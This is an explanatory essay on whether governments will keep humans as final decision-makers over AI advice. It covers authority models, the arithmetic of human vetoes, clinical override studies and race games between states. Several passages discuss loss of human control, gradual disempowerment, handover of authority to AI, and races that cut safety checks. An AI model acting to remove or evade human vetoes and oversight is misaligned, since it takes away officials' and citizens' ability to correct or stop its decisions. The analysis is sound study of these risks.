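# Will governments keep humans as final decision-makers when AI advice is better?

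## What does it mean for humans to have the final say in government?

In almost every state, people make the government's decisions. A president signs or vetoes a bill, a minister orders a town to evacuate, a judge sends someone to prison, and the public can find out who did it. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) lists bail, immigration, welfare eligibility and child protection among the fields where artificial intelligence (AI) systems now assist officials. As long as these systems are plainly worse than the officials, few people have reason to ask who should decide. The question gets harder if the systems' advice is better, and harder still if voters and rival governments can see that it is.

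By late 2026, heads of government and of AI companies were taking public positions on whether humans should keep the final say. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Burnham wants this principle to be central to an international "Manchester Compact". A few days earlier, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, had called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea". Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, also rejected AI rule. He was responding to a report in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) that some Anthropic employees favour handing authority to superintelligent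 systems. On 1 December, Marshall wrote in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* (2026) that the world was nearing a point where key decisions could pass from humans to machines.

"Control" and "handover" are loose words, though. Two people can both insist on human control and have quite different governments in mind.

### The human-authorship norm

The human-authorship norm is the expectation, in law or custom, that identifiable humans make government decisions rather than merely announce them. It takes several forms, which can change independently.

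Written law gives the most definite account of who has the final say. The US Constitution requires the President to sign a bill that the President approves. The US Department of Justice's *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005) concludes that a subordinate may affix the President's signature, for example by autopen, a machine that reproduces handwriting. But the opinion concerns a bill that the President has already decided to approve, so on this reading the decision stays with the President even when a machine signs. Few legal texts explicitly require the decision-maker to be human. They name an office, and their drafters assumed that a person would hold it.

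Other parts of the norm rest on unwritten convention. In parliamentary systems, ministers are personally responsible for decisions made under their authority, must answer to parliament for them, and can lose their posts over them. Engin and colleagues describe the result as a chain of identifiable links from civil servant to minister to parliament to electorate. Much of this is practice that no court enforces, so it can weaken without any vote to repeal it.

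Public expectation is vaguer still, but politicians appeal to it. In an interview reported by Mills, Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, argued that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". A parliament could amend a statute to let a machine decide while most voters still thought a person should, or it could keep a statute that requires a person to decide after voters had stopped caring who wrote the order.

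Engin and colleagues argue for a human decision-maker on grounds of accountability, and leave open whether human judgement is better. They distinguish accountability from answerability, which an AI system can have because auditors can read its logs and inspect its reasoning. Accountability needs someone who bears responsibility and whom others can punish, remove or overrule. Whether that argument succeeds is a matter for moral philosophy, but it does describe what the norm of human final say protects in practice, which is having somebody to blame and replace.

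### A minister signs an evacuation order

Suppose a river is rising at two in the morning. By law, the interior minister can order an evacuation. An AI system that reads river gauges, weather forecasts and traffic data has drafted an order to empty three districts by six o'clock, leave the hospital where it is and close the old bridge. The minister reads the draft and signs it.

Formal authority is the legal right to make a decision, while effective authority is actual influence over the outcome. An official who signs an order drafted by an AI has formal authority throughout, but the signed order in the archive won't show whether she also had effective authority. She may have called the duty hydrologist, learned that the draft had missed a care home in a fourth district, and added it. Or she may have had only four minutes and nothing to compare the draft with.

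The distinction between the right to decide and "real authority", meaning effective control over decisions, comes from an economics paper, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997). The paper models how someone can keep the right to decide but lose real authority. In the model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate, and she does so when she has informed herself and disagrees. When she has not informed herself, she approves the proposal, because any change she made without that information would probably make things worse.

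Put the minister in the superior's place and the AI system in the subordinate's. Let E be the probability that she finds out for herself which plan is best, and e the probability that the system has found the plan that is best by its own objectives. Let B be the benefit of the plan she would choose if fully informed, and α the fraction of B that she can expect from the system's preferred plan. The closer the system's objectives are to hers, the nearer α is to 1. Informing herself costs her g(E) in time and effort. Her expected benefit is then

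EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

The first term covers the nights when she knows enough to choose, and the second covers the nights when she signs what the system proposes. If E is 0.1 and e is 0.95, she has formal authority on all 100 nights out of 100, but she makes her own choice on 10 and signs the system's plan on about 86. On the rest, neither has a plan and nothing happens.

The formula also implies that a sensible minister checks less as the system improves, even without automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Before costs, a small increase in E gains her (1 − αe)B for each unit of probability. With a mediocre system, where for example e = 0.6 and α = 0.5, that is 0.7B. With an excellent one, where both are 0.95, it is a little under 0.1B. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency also reduce checking, since both leave the superior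 less time to investigate. A minister responding to a flood at night faces both, because the decision is urgent and she still has her ordinary workload.

The model describes human subordinates with career interests and private benefits, so it applies only loosely to an AI system. The system's objectives can differ from the minister's because its training was faulty or because its designers forgot to measure something. The result about checking does not depend on the cause of the difference.

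Leaders often lacked effective authority over government decisions before AI. Aghion and Tirole observe that a country's president controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. In an ordinary bureaucracy, other people influence the rest, such as a permanent secretary, a regional commander, or the hydrologist, and a parliamentary committee can summon them to explain their reasoning. AI adds a new problem because when a minister signs an AI-drafted order that nobody has examined, no human has effective authority over the decision.

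### Five arrangements

The AI-drafted order is one of several ways to run the same evacuation. In order of how much they leave to the machine:

1. AI supplies facts. The system forecasts the water level street by street. The minister's staff draw up the plans and she chooses one.
2. AI ranks options. The system drafts several plans and orders them by expected deaths and cost. She picks from the list.
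3. AI sets the default. One finished order is on her desk. It takes effect when she signs, and changing it takes work and a reason.
4. AI acts unless a human vetoes. The system will issue the order at three o'clock unless she stops it.
5. AI acts alone. The system sends the alerts, closes the bridge and directs the buses, and she reads about it at breakfast.

The first three require no change in the law. After that, someone has to give the system legal power to issue orders, and that change is easy to see. It also reverses the effect of a minister's silence. If the minister sleeps through the telephone call, people stay at home under a default order but are sent out under an order subject to veto. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes more generally that letting a system execute actions it could previously only recommend can change their speed, scope and reversibility and remove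 a chance to review them beforehand.

Effective authority starts to shift much earlier, when the system ranks options or even when it supplies facts. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) traces the shift back further, to how the problem is defined, with need treated as a predicted cost and risk as a probability. In the flood, a system that measures danger by depth of water will overlook a street that stays dry but loses the electricity for its residents' ventilators, so the minister never sees a plan for that street.

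People who argue publicly about this often don't make clear which arrangement they would accept. One of Burnham's proposed guardrails is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in. A veto with reasonable warning time might well satisfy it. Castro reports that Amodei distinguishes between AI governing society and AI completing a particular task from beginning to end. That distinction works for designing a drug, but evacuating a town is both such a task and an act of government that forces people out of their homes.

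There is a fair case that a government could let the system act alone and still be in charge. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they point out that losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A cabinet that writes the evacuation policy, reviews the results each year and can rewrite the rules keeps an important form of control, even if no minister sees the individual orders. Engin and colleagues accept this reasoning for most decisions but not for what they call the non-delegable core, which covers decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercion, irreversible consequences, or moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. They argue that writing the rules is not enough for these decisions because the hard cases are the ones the rules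 did not foresee. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) likewise would give AI less decision power as risk rises, confining it to a supporting role in high-risk operations.

People can disagree about where to draw the boundary of that class, but they need to draw it somewhere. An automatic detention order would be good evidence that the human-authorship norm is collapsing, but an automatic parking fine is not.

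### Surviving, surviving in name only, failing

For these more important decisions, the norm survives if the law gives a named official the power to reject or change an AI system's proposal before it takes effect, and the official can use that power in practice. This is a human veto, whether the official has to sign or only has the chance to object. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that using a veto takes adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) proposes a similar test for research teams: the person approving must be able to inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or refer it to someone more senior. Displaying an explanation or a confidence score does not meet the test by itself, since neither has reliably improved the joint performance of people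 and machines.

If officials keep their legal power but those conditions no longer hold, human approval is only a formality, and an official may be blamed for an outcome they could not have changed.

The norm fails when a statute, a decree or a settled official practice lets AI decisions of this kind take effect with no human able to stop them first. It can fail in a single area, such as border control or benefit fraud. The largest failure would be a handover, meaning a deliberate transfer of final authority over society's direction from humans to AI systems, but the norm could fail in many departments without one.

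If humans lose the final say, that should be fairly easy to observe, because the change is usually recorded in a legal text or an operating manual. It is much harder to tell whether officials who keep the final say on paper still exercise it. How often they reject proposals is an ambiguous measure, because even a careful minister would approve nearly everything from an excellent system. Better evidence would be how long officials spend on each case, whether they catch errors that an auditor has planted, whether refusing takes more paperwork than agreeing, and whether they can explain their reasons to a court in their own words. By these tests, a veto could be real if officials had twelve hours' notice and a staffed desk, but not if they had ninety seconds' notice for each of forty districts.

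Australia's Robodebt scheme issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Engin and colleagues recount that the government progressively removed human review of the notices, that hundreds of thousands of debts later proved unlawful, and that it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. The case shows the danger of removing human review, but it is weaker evidence about what governments do with good advice, because the system's output was bad.

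### Why better advice does not settle who decides

The claim that AI should decide because it gives better advice depends on a further premise, roughly that decisions belong to whoever makes them best. People do not usually accept this premise elsewhere. A patient may believe everything a surgeon says and still keep the right to refuse the operation, and *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) notes that employees can trust a system's advice without accepting its right to determine their actions. Some decisions also depend on more than accurate prediction. A system may predict a flood more accurately than any person, but whether to risk moving frail patients to spare them a smaller risk of drowning depends on how one weighs the two risks, which a better forecast doesn't settle. And a government can often benefit from the advice while keeping the decision, simply by following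 the advice. But keeping officials in charge does harm if they mostly make things worse when they overrule the system, or if people die while they deliberate, and Engin and colleagues concede that declining to deploy a capable system can fail the public. The premise may therefore be right for some decisions, but it needs its own argument.

Three pressures work against the norm. Competitive pressure is the disadvantage a government faces if its decision process is slower or weaker than its rivals'. Emergencies bring emergency powers, which legally allow an executive to act faster and with fewer checks during a declared crisis. Gradual delegation is the transfer of effective authority to AI through many small steps, without anyone deciding to transfer power. Constitutional rules, the moral argument for human rule, and public resistance support the norm. The first two pressures are strongest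 under visible superiority, when voters, officials or rivals can see that AI-advised decisions are better and attribute the improvement to the AI. Gradual delegation can happen without visible superiority, since an overworked department may rely on the system because it is convenient.

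## When could anyone see that AI advice is better, and what does a human veto then cost?

To see whether AI advice is better, people need a fair comparison between AI and human experts. The clearest comparisons so far come from forecasting and medical diagnosis, both of which governments do or pay for. How far the results apply to governing depends on what the tests measured.

### Forecasting and diagnosis

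Governments forecast tax receipts and wars. Metaculus, a website where people and programs put probabilities on future events, regularly compares professional forecasters with AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the latest round a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large about 93% of the time. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

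The best bots caught up within about a year, but a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A government that buys a forecasting system gets expert-level advice only if somebody there can tell a good system from a mediocre one.

AI systems did better still in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows a bot in first place on the leaderboard for 20 August 2026. AI systems finished first and second, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026). De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

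Some of the questions on another test, ForecastBench, come from data series on armed conflict and the economy, which officials also follow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that Metaculus's questions are all short-term, and that if an AI system is tied to market prices, its forecasts will move whenever the market does, even when the market is overreacting to news. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but it is right about the short-term questions, and this matters a good deal for government.

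In medicine the gap is much wider. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system that orders tests step by step and has several simulated doctors argue about the case before it settles on a diagnosis. The journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right in 22% without reference materials and in 36% with textbooks and internet search. On a set of emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

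The physicians were generalists and internists. 박 relays an objection from the news site TechCrunch that hospitals normally send such hard cases to specialists or a team. The objection is weaker for the emergency cases, which are more ordinary. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the study was a simulation and did not show how patients would fare. A hospital in Boston is due to test the system on real patients.

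None of these tests involved writing a budget or running an evacuation. Decisions are also harder to check than predictions. A forecast of next month's inflation can be compared with the actual figure, whatever the forecast was. A minister deciding whether to evacuate a town needs to know what would happen under each choice, but she will see the result of only the one she makes. The case that AI would make better government decisions is therefore an inference from its skill at parts of the job. That inference is reasonable where a decision depends mostly on a forecast or a diagnosis, and weaker where it depends on judging what a policy will do.

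### Where an advantage would show

Few government decisions are like a Metaculus question, which closes on a fixed date, has an answer that everybody accepts, and gets forecasts from hundreds of people.

Whether anyone can see that AI advice is better depends partly on the number of comparable decisions. By the standard formula, an auditor needs roughly 3,200 decisions from each of two processes to have an 80% chance of telling a 92% success rate from a 90% one. If the rates were 83% and 36%, about 15 from each would be enough. A tax office makes thousands of similar decisions a week, but a finance ministry writes one budget a year, so even a large improvement in budgets could go unnoticed for a generation.

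A budget's results also take years to appear and have many causes. If growth picks up, the reason may be the budget or the oil price. People also disagree about what a good result would be. If an AI-drafted budget lowers the national debt but lengthens hospital waiting lists, one party will call it a success and another a disgrace, without either being wrong about the facts. Prevention has a further problem, because an evacuation looks like a waste of money if the flood never comes, even if the evidence justified the order.

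A high success rate means little by itself. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record on questions like whether the sun will rise is unimpressive, so the only way to grade forecasters is to compare them with each other. Governments rarely give the same decision to two deciders. They could do so more often by having an AI system make a sealed recommendation while officials decide without it, then comparing the two later. This would work for predicting floods or spotting fraudulent claims, but less well for decisions that change the outcome, since nobody would learn how the option not chosen would have turned out.

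Activity is easier to observe than results, and studies of programmers show how much the two can differ. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2, and the share that the company later reversed had not risen. This was a success by the company's own measure, but the share of changes that any human reviewed had fallen from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer had written a comment had fallen from about 39% to 21%. The researchers say that their checks do not show the value of the added code.

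Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed output further, from code to release and use, for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Developers who adopted the full range of AI tools saved 180% more changes to their code, but they worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. The number of new apps generally grew in four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow in any of them. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller increase in releases to human work that the tools had not sped up, such as review. They cannot tell whether the extra apps were poor or users had not found them yet.

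A benefits office that adopts AI could produce the same kind of figures. It could announce within weeks that it decides three times as many claims a day, but learning whether the right people got the money might take an audit and several court cases. So the human-authorship norm can come under pressure before AI advice is better, and it can face no pressure even where AI advice is better, as with the budget.

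### The arithmetic of a veto

If AI advice is better and everyone can see it, the harm done by a human veto depends on which of the AI's answers the human changes.

If an AI system gets 90% of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right and officials approve all its answers, 900 decisions are right and 100 are wrong. If a reviewer instead overrides 100 answers at random, about 10 of them will be wrong and 90 right. Because the questions are yes-or-no, each override either corrects a wrong answer or reverses a right one, so about 900 − 90 + 10 = 820 decisions are right and accuracy falls to 82%. If she is good at spotting errors and 60 of her 100 overrides correct one, 900 − 40 + 60 = 920 decisions are right and accuracy rises to 92%.

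In general, if she makes n overrides and k of them hit errors, the number of right decisions changes by

k − (n − k) = 2k − n,

which is positive only if k is more than half of n. Review improves accuracy only when more than half of overrides hit errors.

The system's accuracy does not appear in that rule, but it determines how hard the rule is to meet. Let a be the system's accuracy, h the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer overrides, and f the share of its right answers that she overrides. Review helps when h(1 − a) > fa, or

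h/f > a/(1 − a).

If a system is right 90% of the time, a reviewer's overrides raise accuracy only if she is more than 9 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. If the system is right 99% of the time, she must be more than 99 times as likely. The reviewer who caught 60 errors overrode 60% of the wrong answers and about 4.4% of the right ones, a ratio of 13.5. If those rates hold with the 99% system, in 1,000 cases she corrects 6 of the 10 errors but overrides 44 right answers, which lowers accuracy from 99% to about 95%. The same rates raised accuracy with the 90% system.

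She might notice that the system has improved and override it less. But with only 10 errors to find, she cannot improve the total if she makes 20 or more overrides. Improving it is even harder when decisions have more than two possible answers, because she may replace one wrong plan with another. If she finds the right answer for only half of the errors she catches, two-thirds of her overrides must be of wrong answers for her to break even.

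The calculations so far treat every error as equally bad. Suppose instead that leaving people in the path of a flood does 20 times as much harm as evacuating them needlessly, and that the official can only change "stay" to "leave". An override then prevents 20 units of harm if it corrects an error and causes 1 unit if it is wrong, so review reduces total harm as long as more than 1 override in 21 is right. A success rate of 1 in 10, which lowered accuracy by eight percentage points in the earlier example, would reduce harm here. If the official can only change "leave" to "stay", more than 20 in every 21 overrides have to be right for review to reduce harm.

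Catastrophic errors are thus a good argument only for a veto that lets officials choose the safer course. Even that veto would prevent fewer disasters if the system's designers gave it the same weights, because the system would already order an evacuation whenever it estimated the chance of a flood at above 1 in 21. An official adds most where the designers got the weights wrong or left something out. She may also catch a mistake that the system is making everywhere at once. For example, a faulty river gauge could spoil the system's orders for forty districts in the same minute, whereas forty local engineers would be unlikely to all make the same error at once.

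The arithmetic leaves out the time review takes, which matters most in war. It also doesn't show how often real reviewers catch errors.

### How well people override

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove the same rule more generally. If the AI is more accurate than the human, and the final decision always matches their answer when they agree, then the pair is more accurate than either alone exactly when more than half of the human's overrides occur where the AI is wrong. They apply the theory to seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer, and made a final decision. An override means that the clinician disagreed with the AI and kept the original diagnosis. The last column of the table follows from the counts in the paper.

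| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
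| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

Wherever the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, fewer than half of their overrides were right, and the final decisions were less accurate than the AI's. On the knee scans, clinicians overrode the AI correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times. Wherever the clinicians were more accurate, even by a single point, they overrode well, and the final decisions were more accurate than either the clinicians' or the AI's alone. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, and the X-ray study had only seven orthopaedists and twelve images, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the pattern is consistent.

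Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes human correction, but their counts are at least as much evidence of stubbornness. In all four studies where the AI was better, clinicians who disagreed with it kept their own answer more than two-thirds of the time, and 87% of the time on the knee scans. When they overrode it, they were wrong more often than right. People can also defer too much, but that was not the main problem here.

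Earlier experiments had similar results. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an official with a veto would. Combinations beat humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 worse than whichever was better, the human or the AI. The combination did 0.46 better than the human when the human was better alone, but 0.54 worse than the AI when the AI was better alone.

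One experiment in Vaccaro and colleagues' collection used the same set-up for several tasks. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, and the two together scored 69%. People scored 81% at identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, and the two together scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. If so, officials would use a veto best on tasks where they already outperform the AI.

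Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but language models, which can discuss a case and answer questions, have not changed the result so far. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search and analyse the newer literature on generative AI, drawing 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations beat humans alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, combinations fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the human or the AI. That second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and the analysis covers only peer-reviewed work, so it will lag behind the newest models. But if the veto arithmetic is right, better models would tend to make the shortfall larger unless reviewers also improve.

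Judging by these results, officials with AI advice and a veto would usually do better than unaided officials, but worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI is stronger. The loss from keeping the veto on those tasks varies a great deal. With the hotel reviews, people who kept the final say got 14 of the 18 points that full automation would have added. On the knee scans, they got about 1 point of 4. A rival government without a veto would therefore lead by a small share of the benefit from AI in the first case and by most of it in the second.

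Some ways of working avoid the loss. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although this is a correlation across very different experiments. In a government, that could mean leaving the flood forecast to the system and asking the minister only how much risk to accept for the hospital's patients. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes successful teams in which a standard algorithm suggested how much stock to order, a language model revised the suggestion, and a person made the final decision. These teams scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives: a person with the algorithm, and the language model with the algorithm.

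Stock orders recur, and a bad one soon leads to empty shelves or a full warehouse, which may be how people learned when to depart from the model's advice. Officials who review parking appeals or flood warnings could learn the same way if someone told them how their overrides turned out. Officials who review budgets mostly could not, so their veto may be doing a lot of harm or none, and a rival government would find it as hard to tell as they do.

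## Why would competition push governments to remove the human step?

On tasks where AI is stronger than officials, a government that keeps a human veto gives up part of the benefit. It could accept that loss indefinitely if no other government could exploit it. The argument that competition will end the veto therefore depends on rivals, and it runs as follows:

1. For some decisions, a human veto makes a government slower or less accurate.
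2. A rival that drops its own veto gains an advantage, partly at that government's expense.
3. The government fears falling behind more than it fears the accidents and public anger that dropping the veto could cause.
4. It cannot count on its rivals to keep their vetoes.
5. It therefore drops its own, and its rivals, reasoning the same way, drop theirs.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) draw a stronger conclusion, that those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually be replaced by those who do not. The studies of clinicians and forecasters support the first step of this argument for some tasks. The rest of the argument depends on the size of the gains and losses.

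### A game between two states

Suppose two rival states use equally good AI systems to decide on sanctions and responses to cyberattacks, and each can keep or drop the human veto. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 10. If only one drops it, that state gains 4 from acting sooner and the other loses 6. The loss is larger because the slower state may lose something it needs, such as its power grid, while the faster state adds to what it already has. If both drop the veto, neither is faster, so these gains and losses disappear.

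Dropping the veto also causes harms that do not depend on the rival. Accidents will happen that an official would have stopped. The state will also lose legitimacy, meaning that citizens, courts or allies become less willing to accept its decisions. The table gives one state's payoffs at three levels of these harms.

| Cost of accidents | Cost in legitimacy | Both keep the veto | Only this state drops it | Only the rival drops it | Both drop it | Type of game |
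|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 12 | 4 | 8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 5 | Trust dilemma |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 | No reason to drop |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state gets a higher payoff by dropping the veto, whether its rival keeps it (12 instead of 10) or drops it (8 instead of 4). Both therefore drop it and get 8, when they could have had 10 by keeping it. In the trust dilemma, a state does best by matching what it expects its rival to do, whether that is keeping the veto (10 instead of 9) or dropping it (5 instead of 4). When dropping the veto does the most harm to the state that drops it, keeping it is better whatever the rival does.

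If C is the total cost of dropping the veto, then dropping pays against a rival that keeps its veto when C is below 4, and against a rival that has dropped it when C is below 6. Between those values, the choice depends on p, the probability that the rival keeps its veto. The expected benefit of dropping is 4p + 6(1 − p) − C, so a state should keep its veto if

p > (6 − C)/2.

When C is 5, the state needs to think its rival is more likely than not to keep the veto. When C is 4.5, it needs to be 75% sure, and when C is 5.5, only 25%. The numbers are invented, and only their order should carry much weight. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the same point about its own payoff tables.

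Published studies differ on which game best describes competition between states. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests how language models handle strategic dilemmas, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a trust dilemma. In one of its scenarios, a defence minister asks whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended accelerating and Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limits, so a government's choice of AI adviser could affect which game it thinks it is playing.

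*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer to hold back if it expected its rival to do the same. Racing could start a war, produce a system that nobody controls, or give the few people who control it the means to seize power at home. But the paper also shows how fear can override the preference to hold back. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build.

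These dangers are specific to superintelligence. Dropping the human veto on sanctions does not threaten human survival, so the potential harm from accidents may be low enough for a prisoner's dilemma. But most government decisions do not affect a foreign rival. Sweden loses nothing if Denmark handles parking appeals faster, so any case for dropping the veto on such decisions has to rest on domestic benefits.

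People in one experiment behaved much as they would in a trust dilemma. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a race of at least five rounds. A safe move advanced a player one step, while an unsafe move advanced the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe move also raised the risk of a setback for a player who went on to win or tie, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

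Contrary to the researchers' registered predictions, players were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. But in the fullest version of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe move among the 338 players were more than 80% higher after the opponent had made one. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, was less certain, reaching statistical significance in only one of the two fullest versions. These results are exploratory, and the players were individuals acting without a cabinet or electorate.

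### How much checking a racer gives up

Governments can also weaken a veto without dropping it, for example by giving officials less notice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of choice, which is a matter of degree. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e (for enmity) measures how much the team minds losing.

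Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. The cut also costs it ε/n, because it wins one race in n and is then more likely to cause a disaster. Teams stop cutting when the two effects balance, which gives

s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If two teams mind losing only half as much, they take full precautions and the risk is zero. When μ and e are both 1 and the two teams know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader who is only slightly ahead has to cut safety to stay ahead.

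If safety in the model represents human checking, the model implies that governments will check least when they have many hostile rivals and when skipping a check matters more than having a better AI. But it probably exaggerates the pressure. Its race has one finish line and one winner, whereas a real government that is slow with sanctions this year will still exist next year. The model also has no penalty for losing legitimacy.

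The finding also concerns knowledge of capabilities. Knowledge of a rival's conduct can have the opposite effect, because two states in a trust dilemma will both keep the human veto if each can see that the other has kept it.

### Defeat, imitation and fast-moving firms

If faster rivals regularly conquered slow governments, only governments without a human veto would eventually be left, whatever anyone preferred. But inefficient states often survive. In *State Death*, a study of two hundred years of invasion and occupation, Fazal found that a state's survival depended largely on geography and on norms about conquest. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were the most likely to disappear. Since 1945 a norm against conquest, which Fazal credits to the United States, has largely prevented violent takeovers. She warns that the norm could erode if American power or preferences changed.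 A state can also lose a battle or a province without disappearing, so armed forces still strongly fear defeat even where conquest is rare.

A government may also copy a successful rival before it suffers any defeat. *Technological Change and the International System* examines two hundred years of evidence and finds that states adopt new technology to avoid becoming vulnerable to attack or coercion, and do so faster when power is spread more evenly among them. This is good evidence that governments will adopt AI, but weaker evidence that they will drop the human veto, since a state can buy the same AI as its rival and leave officials in charge of it. Before copying a rival that had removed the veto, a government would need to know that the rival's decisions had improved and that removing the veto was the reason, which it often cannot tell even about its own decisions.

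Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. They argue that this uncertainty can make states fear that a rival is overtaking them. They also argue that many Americans already believe a race is under way, although China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. A government could therefore drop its veto to match an advantage that its rival does not have.

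Domestic firms can put pressure on a government even when it has no foreign rival. Kulveit and colleagues describe "governance gaps" in which employers must follow wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions for human workers, but face few equivalent costs for AI systems. Firms that delegate more to AI therefore gain an advantage over firms that delegate less, and they may change faster than regulators can respond. For example, a financial regulator's staff might read every application for a new product while banks' AI systems design a new product every hour. The regulator could hire more staff, make the banks wait, or let its own AI approve the products. The software company whose developers doubled their output had a similar choice, and it ended up with less human review.

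A regulator can legally forbid a firm to act until a person has approved, which a state cannot do to a foreign rival. Medicines regulators, for example, make drug companies wait years for approval. But governments may not keep using this power. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), the most obvious disadvantages of restraining AI development will grow as the economy, the military and daily life come to depend on AI, even if continuing development is the greater risk. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, observes that large American technology companies can already influence legislators.

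### States that need their citizens less

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that governments serve their citizens partly because people vote and partly because states depend on them for taxes, work and military service. This dependence gives even a dictator some reason to keep people educated and reasonably content. Drawing on Charles Tilly, they argue that it helped make states more responsive, because a government that needed skilled workers and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

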